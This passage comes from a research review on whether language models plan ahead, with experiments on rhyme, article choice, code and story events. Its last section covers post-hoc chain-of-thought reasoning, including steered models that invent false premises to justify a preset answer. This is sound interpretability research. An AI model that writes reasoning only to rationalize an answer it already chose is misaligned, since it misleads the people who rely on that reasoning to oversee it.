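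In a test on Gemma-2-9B, text decoded from the model's state did not reflect the next paragraph's topic until the line break. The similarity between the decoded text and the second topic, averaged over 20 pairs of topics, was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. A model that can attend to its prompt has little need to encode the next topic while generating text about the current one.

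The longest-range predictions come from *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), which covers properties of entire responses. Dong, Zhou and colleagues trained probes with one hidden layer on the activations of eight open models at the end of the prompt. The probes predicted all six properties to some degree: the response's length, the number of reasoning steps, which animal would appear in a story, the answer to a multiple-choice question after an explanation, whether the answer would be correct, and whether the model would judge a statement accurately. They also worked, though less accurately, on data sets they hadn't been trained on. Within each model family, the probes scored better on larger models.

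Dong and colleagues take this as strong evidence that models plan at least part of a response in advance. But for the last four properties, they compared the probes with random guessing. Someone who had read only the prompt could often do better than that. For example, the wording of a mathematics problem gives a good idea of how hard it will be to answer correctly.

They also found that the probes' accuracy dropped in the middle of a response and recovered towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overview, then writes more locally, and becomes clearer about the outcome as text accumulates. But they trained the probes on activations from the end of the prompt and tested them on activations from later tokens, where the model might encode the same information differently. The information may also have stayed at the prompt, where attention could still reach it. The drop in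 accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model's plan had weakened.

Dong and colleagues leave open whether the activations they probed influence the response. Hanna and Ameisen tested one of the six properties in the animal experiment described earlier. Patching the last token of the prompt rarely produced the other prompt's animal. The animal changed in fewer than 30% of cases, even though the patch forced the model to begin its continuation with the other prompt's first word. The patch had a larger effect on Llama-3 8B, the only model used in both studies, than on the others.

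The patch left the rest of the prompt unchanged, so the cached keys and values there could still hold an early choice of animal. Patching all of them too wouldn't show whether the model chose early, because it would amount to giving the model the other prompt.

Hanna and Ameisen have another reason to doubt that the models plan which animal will appear. In one story, two people are polishing a car when "a small, curious fox" runs into the garage. Many animals are small and curious, so the model could have written everything before "fox" without having chosen the animal.

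## Does a language model use the rhyme that a probe can read?

A model can write "a small, curious" without having chosen the word "fox", but choosing late is riskier in a rhyming couplet. If the model picks the rhyme only at the end of the second line, the words it has already written may leave no rhyming word that makes sense. Couplets are therefore a good place to look for a future word that a model both stores and uses.

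### The rabbit couplet

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a planned rhyme in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." They had expected the model to improvise, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

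The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder to see what the model was computing. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that imitates the model's internal computations using many more units (30 million here), only a few of which are active at a time. These units are called features, and many of them respond to a single word or idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

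The team then altered these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit." When they injected a "green" feature found in another poem, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They also tried the "green" intervention at each token of the prompt in turn, and it changed the line's last word only when applied at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a word's feature made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

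So this model does use the signal at the line break. The signal seems to specify more than a sound, because "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it". It also does more than set a topic. If the injected feature had only made the line about green things, "green" could have appeared anywhere in the line, but it came at the end.

However, the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that the team published neither the strength of their interventions nor baseline probabilities.

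Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied the same couplet in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model along the difference between them.

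Strong enough steering made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. But it worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit also put cheese into the description, which makes a mouse a more likely subject anyway. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence that the line break specifies a last word than the "green" experiment is.

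### Reading the rhyme in open models

Only Anthropic can run these experiments on its own models, so other researchers have used open ones. In the couplet experiment described at the start, Ma and Rui trained separate probes for the last word of the first line ("fright"), the line break and the first few tokens of the second line.

Probes at "fright" did well, as expected, because that word determines the rhyme. Probes at the line break also did well in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. Probes on the second line did much worse, even though those tokens are closer to the rhyming word. In the noisy systems discussed earlier, by contrast, an output becomes easier to decode as it gets closer. A transformer need not follow this pattern, because later tokens can attend to the line break.

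Ma and Rui measured how much better a probe did at the line break than at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. It wasn't clearly above zero in Qwen3 or Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, but it was in the largest model of each family. These results alone might suggest that large models generally plan their rhymes at the line break.

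### Patching the line break

Ma and Rui then tested whether the models use this information. They wrote five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". Both prompts in a pair included the same start to the second line, here "and hoped that". They patched activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, let the model finish the second line, and repeated this 20 times for each pair. They counted how many of the 100 lines rhymed with the word from the other prompt.

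A successful patch produced "and hoped that someone would appear." Ma and Rui patched each layer separately and also all layers at once. The table shows how often the all-layer patch produced the other prompt's rhyme in four of the models.

| Model | Patch at the first line's last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
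| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Ma and Rui tested 14 models. Patching the line break had much effect only in Gemma-3-27B, and in the other 13 the success rate was never above 7%. Patching the last word worked in nearly every model except the smallest Qwen3 ones. Replacing the vector at that word with zeros, or with a vector from a sentence about the weather, almost never produced the target rhyme, so the patch didn't work just by disrupting the model.

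In Gemma-3-12B, probes predicted the rhyme better at the line break than at the next token. But replacing everything at the line break changed none of the 100 rhymes, so the model did not use the signal there to choose the line's ending.

Five pairs of prompts is a small sample, but Jacopin found much the same in a larger experiment on Gemma-2-2B. The prompts were pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. Jacopin replaced one poem's vectors at the following line break with the other's, at every layer, and let the model write the fourth line. That line had the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 when no vectors were replaced, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two poems' vectors did differ, so the line break carried some information about the word before it.

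That information did have some effect. The new line opened with the other poem's third-line rhyme word 33 times, compared with 4 times without the patch. So a signal can affect the next word without detectably affecting the word that a probe was trained to predict.

Jacopin saw a stronger version of the same effect after injecting features at the line break in Gemma-2-2B. The injected word, "around", became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the model still didn't rhyme the line with it. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out," which keeps the original rhyme with "about". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an injected word came at the end of the line, so the two models seem to use the line break differently. The comparison isn't exact, because Jacopin chose features by the words they make a model produce, while the Anthropic team chose features that were active when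 Claude was about to write a rhyme. Jacopin's patching result doesn't depend on how the features were chosen.

In most of these models, then, the rhyme depends on the word "fright". A model that attends to "fright" when it needs a rhyme doesn't have to plan one. But patching doesn't prove that these models improvise, because the vector at "fright" might contain candidates such as "night", and the patch would replace those too. This seems less likely in Qwen3 and Llama-3, which treat the comma and line break as a single token. They compute the vector at "fright" before they have any direct sign that the line is over.

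### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

In layer-by-layer patching of Gemma-3-27B, patching "fright" was very effective in the early layers, but patching the line break was not. This reversed around layer 30 of 62. The line-break patch had its largest effect at layer 33, where it produced the other rhyme in 63% of lines (95% interval 48% to 78%). The rate for individual pairs of prompts ranged from 40% to 90%.

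Ma and Rui call this reversal a handoff. It probably happens because attention copies the rhyme information from "fright" to the line break at about layer 30. Patching "fright" before then gives the line break information about "fear" instead. Patching it afterwards has little effect because the model has already copied the information. Patching the line break before layer 30 also has little effect, because the model still copies the information from the unchanged word "fright".

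Ma and Rui examined the model's attention heads to find out which parts of the model do the copying. Each layer has many heads, and each head can draw information from different earlier tokens. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attended from the line break to the first line's last word. Three heads in layers 28 and 30 attended almost entirely to that word.

Replacing any one head's output at the line break had no measurable effect, nor did replacing the top two or three together. Replacing the top five together changed 46% of the rhymes. Someone who had tested the heads only one at a time would have wrongly concluded that none of them mattered.

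Ma and Rui then used a stricter test to isolate the route from "fright" through these heads to the line break. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the vector at "fright" replaced, and saved each head's output at the line break. Then they ran the original prompt and inserted only the saved outputs of the chosen heads. With the top five heads, 57% of the lines took the new rhyme, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole vector. Random sets of heads had no effect. The rate fell when they added more of the high-ranked heads, reaching 32% with 15 heads.

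The 90% figure is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the evidence for the handoff itself is stronger. Ma and Rui repeated the experiment with steering, using ten rhyme sounds and far more prompts. Steering at the line break in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B produced the intended rhyme 85% to 95% of the time. Steering at the line break again had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

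### Steering 23 models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) had already steered a wider range of open models, 23 in all, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They chose ten families of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight", and had another model write 105 first lines for each. For each family, they averaged the activations over 85 lines and kept the other 20 for testing. To steer a model, they multiplied the difference between two families' averages by 1.5 and added the result to the activations at one token in one layer.

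Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. It produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes, except in a few models that rhymed poorly to begin with. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in models of this kind, even at 1 billion parameters. They base this conclusion on the rhymes that steering produces and on changes to the words before the rhyme. The changes to earlier words are better evidence of planning, and the rhymes alone don't support such a broad claim. Steering "brick" towards "-ain" makes the model continue as if the first line had ended in a word like "pain", so any model that can rhyme should produce a word like "rain", even if it chooses that word at the last moment.

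The line-break results are more informative, and they agree with Ma and Rui's about Gemma-3-27B. They also show that size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the line break, since Gemma-2-9B does and the larger Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B don't. Using transcoders, Hanna and Ameisen also found little planning by Qwen3 models in couplets. Ma and Rui leave open what makes Gemma-3-27B different.

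Even Gemma-3-27B doesn't depend entirely on the line break. It still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the line break alone or to the last word of the first line alone, but not when they blocked both. Each therefore seems to act as a backup for the other. A patch at the line break can change the rhyme because it supplies conflicting information, whereas blocking the line break only removes one of two sources.

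### A sound, a word or a starting state?

The signal at the line break is causal in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B, which rules out the unused-signal account for them. The signal might specify "night", or only the sound "-ight", or it might be part of a starting state that leads to a rhyme without representing one. Ma and Rui's patch can't distinguish these possibilities, because it replaces a whole vector and they count any word with the right sound as a success.

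Maar and colleagues found some evidence that a model represents the sound of a coming rhyme at the line break. In Gemma-2-9B, they identified a feature that responds to words that rhyme with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, the feature was also active at the line break after the first line, when a rhyme was still to come, but not at the one after the second. If attention at a line break only copied the sound of the word before it, the feature should have been active at both. In Llama 3.1 8B, which they couldn't steer at the line break, a similar feature responded to the rhyming words but not to the line break after them.

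They also used the Gemma-2-9B feature to steer the model. After a first line ending in "weep", they pushed the model at the line break away from "-eep" and towards "-ight". The model produced the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 samples, with various final words. One line was "For dreams that vanished in the lonely, darkest night," and others ended in "bright", "light" or "might".

This comes close to meeting Ward's standard for a directive representation, which requires that a state can bring about a specific outcome through different behaviours. The outcome here is a sound rather than a word. The signal also differs from the oscillator's starting state, where a disturbance keeps affecting later outputs. Each randomly sampled word disturbs the line, but the line still tends to end in "-ight".

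The reason is probably that the model can attend to the line break again at any point. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma-2-9B that attend to the line break and the last word of the first line from every token of the second line. These heads mostly influence the output towards the end of the line. The signal therefore seems to work more like the stored target g in the earlier example than like the starting value x(0).

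However, the signal could be a record of the past. The counting model needs only the current number and the rule "add 2", and a rhyming model may need only the sound at the end of the first line and a rule to match it. A stored "-ight" could mean "the last line ended this way" or "end the next line this way", and changing it would have the same effect in either case. The feature is inactive after the second line, which favours the second reading, because a record of how the last line ended would be just as accurate there. But a model might keep a record only when it will need one.

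A test with two words from the same rhyme family avoids this ambiguity, because a record of the sound can't determine which of them the model will write. Maar and colleagues tried this with "night" and "light". They gave the models a first line ending in "tight" and steered at the line break towards one word or the other. The steering changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. These effects were smaller than those from steering between rhyme families.

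So the line break in these models may mostly encode a sound, with some information about the word in the larger model. Even the 50-point change could partly reflect the poem's subject. Maar and colleagues computed the steering direction from a few first lines that strongly suggested one of the two words, and lines that suggest "night" probably differ in topic from lines that suggest "light".

When the Anthropic team suppressed "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model switched to "habit", which fits the same rhyme. The activations at the line break therefore seem to have encoded specific words as well as a sound. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models.

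## Does a planned word shape the words that lead to it?

When the Anthropic team suppressed "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and also changed the words before it, from "like a starving" to "a powerful". Each phrase suits the word that follows it.

A change like this is hard to explain if the signal only carries information about what comes next. The oscillator's starting state determines its outputs at steps 30 and 90, but the output at step 30 isn't selected to bring about a particular output at step 90. If a signal for a later word causes a model to produce earlier words that fit that word, the signal behaves more like a goal.

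Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if the same representation of a word causes the model both to write that word more than one token later (forward planning) and to choose words before it that make it fit (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin," a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning, but probably not backward planning, because "is" would be the right next word whatever the capital was.

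### From "accountant" to "an"

The simplest test has only one word between the signal and the planned word. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should write "an" next if the planned word is "accountant" and "a" if it is "bookkeeper". The test used 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 105 of which called for "an".

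All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest models never wrote "an", the 4B and 8B models sometimes did, and the 14B model did in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

The smaller models could often produce the right answer but didn't use it to choose the words before it. This was clearest in a second task, with prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The next word should be "is", because one dog remains. Small models produced "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

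To see how the larger models chose the article, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders. These resemble the cross-layer transcoder in the Claude experiment, but each one imitates the MLP of a single layer. It takes the MLP's input h and computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z holds the activations of 163,840 features. The function f sets negative values to zero, and ĥ approximates the MLP's output. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely.

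A feature circuit maps how features affect one another on one prompt. To draw it, the researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed, so they can calculate each feature's direct effect on later features by simple multiplication. They then trace these effects back from the output, here the word "an".

In the 14B model, the circuit contained features for "accountant" that were active at "is". These features activated others that promote words starting with "acc", and both groups fed into features that promote "an". The "accountant" features seemed to represent the word in any context, and they weren't special planning signals.

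### Turning the features down and up

A circuit drawn with attention held fixed is a hypothesis about the model, so Hanna and Ameisen tested it by changing the features. If a feature has activation z_i and its column in W_dec is d_i, then adding −z_i d_i to the MLP's output removes the feature, and adding 4z_i d_i makes it five times as strong.

They removed the planning features where a model had chosen the right article and amplified them where it had chosen the wrong one. Removal made "an" less likely when "an" was correct. Amplification made it much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models, which suggests that these models have the mechanism but don't activate it strongly enough. These models also had far fewer planning features active when they failed on "an" than when they succeeded. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", probably because the models write "a"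 by default. Amplifying randomly chosen features didn't help.

A simpler mechanism could explain these results. The vector for "accountant" might happen to point partly in the direction that makes "an" more likely, so the feature would promote "an" directly. To check, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the changes while freezing all the other features. The effects became much weaker, and amplification now hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through intermediate features, as in the circuit.

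The results in other languages were mixed. In Spanish, where the article must match the noun's gender, no model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it. The researchers found few planning features there, and changing them did little. Changing them had more effect in Chinese, where nouns take measure words, much as English speakers say a "loaf" of bread. Swapping the planning features between ten sentences, for instance from "bird" to "painting", produced the matching measure word in up to 52% of cases. But about half of that effect remained when the researchers froze the other features, so the simpler mechanism probably plays a larger part in Chinese.

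### Is "an accountant" a single unit?

The model might treat "an accountant" as one long word that takes several tokens. Choosing "an" would then be no more of a plan than choosing the first syllable of a word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this explanation is much less plausible for "is" followed by "1", where they found similar features and effects.

Two of their other results seem to be better evidence against the single-unit explanation. When they supplied the wrong article, the best models still produced the intended noun next 30% to 40% of the time, so the noun can appear without its usual article. They also amplified the planning features in the openings of children's stories. The models often produced the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, even though a stored unit should include the article.

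The story result also shows a limit on what the planning features can do. They help the model choose between "a" and "an" where the text already calls for an article, but they don't reliably lead it to write text where the noun would fit.

### A forecast or a goal?

The prompt might put the model in a state that leads first to "an" and then to "accountant", with neither word serving as a goal. This explanation is harder to rule out. In one version, the prompt promotes the two words separately. The removal test counts against that version, because removing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely.

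In another version, the "accountant" features do help produce "an", but only as part of a forecast. The probability that the next word is "an" is a sum over the nouns that could follow it:

P(an) = Σ P(an, noun)

Suppose people who write "Someone who handles financial records is" continue with "an accountant" 60% of the time, "an auditor" 10%, "a bookkeeper" 25% and "a clerk" 5%. The best forecast for "an" is then 70%, and a model can't compute this without information about which nouns are likely. Training to predict the next token would therefore produce a link from "accountant" to "an" even in a system with no goals. In Wu and colleagues' terms, the noun would be a breadcrumb, because it helps with both the current prediction and a later one.

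If the software picks "a" instead of "an", a model that was only forecasting "accountant" should switch to a word that fits, such as "bookkeeper", whereas a model with "accountant" as its goal should still lead up to it, with a phrase such as "a certified accountant". The wrong-article test comes close to checking this, but Hanna and Ameisen scored only the word straight after the article, so "a certified accountant" would have counted as a failure.

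The results on the dog problems support the view that the planned word is a forecast. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied "is" where the correct answer was a number greater than 1, the 14B and 32B models tended to write "1", which agrees with the verb. A forecast should change in this way when there is new evidence. The smaller models kept the right number, but they also didn't choose verbs to agree with the number.

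Sion distinguishes three things that "planning" can refer to: information about a possible future, the computation that constructs it, and its effect on a choice. The experiments on "a" and "an" provide good evidence of an effect on a choice, but much less evidence about the computation. Hanna and Ameisen describe backward planning as reasoning back from a goal, but a model could instead recall "accountant" from the job description and then apply a learned link from that word to "an".

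Maar and colleagues ran similar tests on their 23 open models by steering at the end of a question. For example, when a model was about to answer "an eye", they steered it towards "heart". In every model, the frequency of "a" or "an" in the answers shifted in the expected direction. But a steering vector can affect the article and the noun by separate routes, so this result alone doesn't show that the noun determined the article.

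One experiment tested whether a planned word shapes the words before it by giving Gemma-3-27B questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The answer began "Now there", and the model had to add a verb and a number. Ten test questions had the answer 1 and ten had the answer 3.

| Effect of steering | Answer 1, steered towards 3 | Answer 3, steered towards 1 |
|---|---|---|
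| Verb changed | 52.8% | 9.4% |
| Number changed | 0.0% | 9.0% |

Steering worked unusually well on the question about keys, producing "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1", so the new verb alone doesn't explain the new number. Maar and colleagues take this as evidence that the model used a planned "1" to choose "is".

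The other column of the table weakens that conclusion. When the correct answer was 1, steering changed the verb to "are" about half the time but never changed the number to 3. If the model's choice of verb depended on a planned number, the verb and the number should usually have changed together. In those cases at least, steering probably changed the verb in some other way.

### Couplets

A couplet is a harder test, because several words lie between the signal and the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines and had them complete the couplets. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, and about 80% if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme.

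The feature circuits suggested that these models begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending become active and make the model attend to the end of the first line, where it picks up the rhyme sound. Amplifying these features early in the second line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens too soon and sometimes keep rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". This late lookup agrees with Ma and Rui's patching results for Qwen3.

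Hanna and Ameisen then tried to replace the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the original rhyme features by −3 and added those of another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, or up to 60% counting vowel rhymes. This is fairly good evidence of forward planning, given how often the models rhyme without intervention.

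The words in between changed too. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered lines diverged from the originals sooner than lines that differed only through random sampling. If the only criterion were whether earlier words change, this result would count as backward planning.

But the new words didn't make the models more likely to produce the new rhyme. The researchers cut the last word from the original and steered lines and asked the models to finish both, with the steering still on. The new rhyme appeared about equally often in each. With the steering off, the models still gave the steered lines the *original* rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The rate for the original lines was close to 100%, but it was bound to be high because the researchers had selected couplets that the models had already rhymed successfully. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily show that the original lines suited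 the old rhyme better.

### Why another test found backward planning

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the first line and the last word, and asked the model to supply a new last word. Only the rest of the second line could then make the original rhyme more likely. In all 23 models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. When the line had been written under steering, the new word fit the steered rhyme at similar rates.

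The rhyme could also influence word choice earlier in the line. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma-2-9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When the researchers steered it towards an "-ain" rhyme, it preferred "sun and rain" after "enduring". They then left the steering off and copied in only the steered outputs of the two attention heads that read from the end of the first line. In four couplets, this recovered 59% to 93% of the steering's effect on the model's preferred continuation.

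This is some of the best evidence of backward planning in an open model. At "enduring", the choice for the next word was between "every" and "sun". Neither rhymes with anything relevant, but "sun and" leads to "rain". A mechanism that only retrieved a rhyming word at the end of the line would not explain a preference for "sun".

The two tests may disagree partly because of their designs. Hanna and Ameisen left both the first line and the steering in place when they asked for the last word, and either could have hidden a small preference created by the second line. The steering vectors used by Maar and colleagues may carry some subject matter as well as a sound, and a change of subject could affect both the middle and the end of a line.

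The two groups agree more about how far before the rhyme a planned word has an effect. The two heads in Gemma-2-9B act mostly near the end of the line. In a minority of Qwen-3 couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific rhyming word, such as "night", that were active just before a phrase like "in the night". The open models may therefore fit a short phrase to the rhyme, but not the whole line.

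### Planned words in prose

Hanna and Ameisen tested these word features outside poetry by amplifying them three, five or seven times in fragments of children's stories. One story normally continued, "She saw a cat and started to follow it". Amplifying the "night" feature changed this to "She saw a cat in the night". Amplifying the "dream" feature often produced "recurring dream".

A case counted as successful if the planned word appeared, the text stayed coherent and the words before it had changed to suit it. Larger models did better, but even the 14B model met all three conditions in only 10% of cases. Stronger steering sometimes forced the word into sentences where it made no sense.

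The single-unit explanation is more plausible here than for "an accountant", because "in the night" is a stock phrase, and a feature that promotes the whole phrase would produce the same result in this test. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the models may plan by promoting short sequences that end in the chosen word.

### Planning in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) define planning differently in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They first look for a feature whose projection onto the model's vocabulary ranks some later token near the top. They then subtract the feature from the activations and let the model continue. They count the model as planning if this changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the later token, and removes the later token from the output.

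The researchers tested Gemma-2-2B on the carrot couplet. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit," but no feature met both requirements. Features for "habit" affected the output only when that word was next, so they concluded that the model had improvised.

They then took 60 short programming problems that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. By their criteria, the model planned on 13 and improvised on 11, and they gave the other 36 neither label. In one problem, the program had to sort a list of pairs by their second value, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was active just before the model wrote a comma. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma, and its program no longer sorted by the second value.

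This definition is looser than Hanna and Ameisen's because it requires the earlier tokens to change but doesn't require the original ones to suit the later token. Any disturbance that changes how the program continues can meet that requirement. For example, closing a bracket early removes everything that would have been inside it.

The same problem appears in another example, where the model had to compute a tetrahedral number, whose formula contains (n+2). Nainani and colleagues traced the plan for "2" back to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the task description. Their prompts introduce each task with "Write a function to", so at "find" the model had probably not yet read which number to compute, and the feature could hardly have been planning the formula. The researchers acknowledge that some features passing their tests seem to respond to several unrelated things.

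Their comparison with the base model, the version before instruction tuning, is more useful. The base model solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for the correct "2" and also for a minus sign that belongs to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign features led it to the right answer. If these features do specify later tokens, some of them specified the wrong token here, and we can tell it was wrong independently of the features because the program failed.

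### Planning events in a story

Stories could show planning over much longer stretches of text. A writer who intends two friends to fall out may first introduce a secret or a debt. Jung and colleagues could decode what kind of event would come several events later in a story, but their steering experiments show why decoding and control need separate tests.

The researchers added the direction that a probe used to predict whether the next event would change a relationship, both at the end of the prompt and at every token the model wrote. In OLMo, at the second-highest strength, this raised the share of events that changed a relationship by 17 percentage points, and subtracting the direction lowered it by 24 points. At the highest strength, the share rose by 26 points and fell by 33, but a few stories broke down.

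Events in Gemma were about as easy to decode. However, both adding and subtracting the direction reduced the share of relationship events at higher strengths, and every steered story degenerated at the two highest strengths. Gemma may still use this information, since the chosen layer or direction may have been wrong.

OLMo's response to the steering doesn't show backward planning either. The steering acted on every token, so it could have made each event more social without any event leading up to a later one. Jung and colleagues accept that their intervention doesn't establish what the signal does at a particular point in a story. To find out, researchers could change the signal once, several events before a quarrel, and check whether the events in between begin to lead up to the quarrel.

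## Does an answer readable before the reasoning mean the model has decided?

Jung and colleagues steered every token of a story, so they couldn't tell whether an early signal had prepared a later event. The same difficulty arises in studies of reasoning, where the target is simpler because it is just the answer to a question. Many language models write out their reasoning, called chain of thought, before they answer. A probe can often predict the answer before the model starts writing this reasoning. If the model has already decided by then, the reasoning may only justify the choice without having influenced it.

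But a decision is more than a tendency. If the early signal is a decision, it should help produce the answer, and the reasoning in between should usually not change that answer.

### Yes-or-no answers

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four yes-or-no tasks. The models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports was plausible.

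Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon. They averaged the activations for training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

The probe scores a new question by how closely the model's activations point along w. The researchers randomly assigned "yes" and "no" to options A and B, so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter. They measured its success by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The table also shows how much the reasoning helped, averaged over the five models.

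| Task | Probe AUC, lowest to highest | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 78% | 80% |
| Social norms | 0.993–0.998 | 86% | 86% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 72% | 82% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 69% | 78% |

Reasoning made almost no difference on the first two tasks, so the models can probably judge those questions while reading them, which would explain why a probe can find the answer before the reasoning starts. Some of the probe's score may come from clues in the wording. One test sentence has a man at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone, and a classifier that saw only the text could learn that "iPhone" tends to go with the answer "yes".

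On logical deduction, reasoning raised the accuracy of the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65% to 90%. Cox and colleagues infer that models work out these answers while they write. The sports results fit this explanation less well, because reasoning helped about as much but the probes predicted the answers much better. Apparently, an answer can be fairly predictable in advance even when reasoning improves it.

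The researchers then took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the answer changed at most 20% of the time. They regard this as direct evidence that the models form their answers before reasoning. However, a model can still attend to the question when it answers, so it could work out the answer then. Removing the reasoning never changed Qwen 2.5 3B's answers on logical deduction, although the probe's AUC there was only 0.69.

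When the researchers instead inserted reasoning containing a mistake, the models often followed the mistake. On anachronisms, where the probes were nearly perfect, between 52% and 78% of the answers changed. This means the early answer was open to revision, but it doesn't prove that the models had decided nothing, since people also abandon decisions when they hear an argument against them.

### Steering the answer

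To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues steered the models along it while the models wrote, and compared this with adding random directions of the same length at right angles to w. Steering along w changed more answers in every case, by the widest margin in the two biggest models. The random directions also changed many answers, in some cases about half, which is the rate we would expect if the model's reasoning had broken down and it was guessing.

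So the direction influences the answer, but Cox and colleagues applied it at every token after the prompt and left the activations at the colon, where the probe had found the answer, unchanged. In the equation for a linear system with inputs, this changes the inputs u(s) and not the starting state x(0). Steering at every token can produce an answer even if the starting state contributed little to it. They acknowledge that part of the effect may come from steering the model towards a particular final token, and they suggest stopping the steering before the model gives its answer.

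Their reply to this worry is based on what the steered models wrote. One model correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi to be implausible, but under steering it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. If steering only affected the final token, the reasoning should have stayed the same. In other cases, only the answer changed. One model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they were. The researchers take such cases as evidence that the direction can change the answer without first changing the written reasoning.

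The invented premises are good evidence that w has a meaning beyond the token "yes" or "no". They don't show that a stored answer caused the model to look for support, because the steering also acted on each word of the reasoning. A push towards "plausible" could have produced the false premises directly. A push on the final token would explain the cases with correct reasoning and a wrong answer. Many of the steered texts were also incoherent. In a random sample of 200, an AI judge found 47 that invented premises to fit the answer, 40 that reasoned correctly but drew the wrong conclusion, and 108 that had false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

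Cox and colleagues suggest that w stands for general concepts such as "implausible" rather than for "my answer is A". In Millikan's terms, such a signal would describe the sentence in the question rather than direct the model to give an answer. The answer may follow easily from the description, but a model can contain the information that a sentence is implausible before anything in it has determined what it will write.

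The results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model (one trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering). The probes did worse on every task except anachronisms. Even on that task, steering along w changed only slightly more answers than steering in random directions. Cox and colleagues speculate that reasoning models depend more on what they write.

### Tool calls

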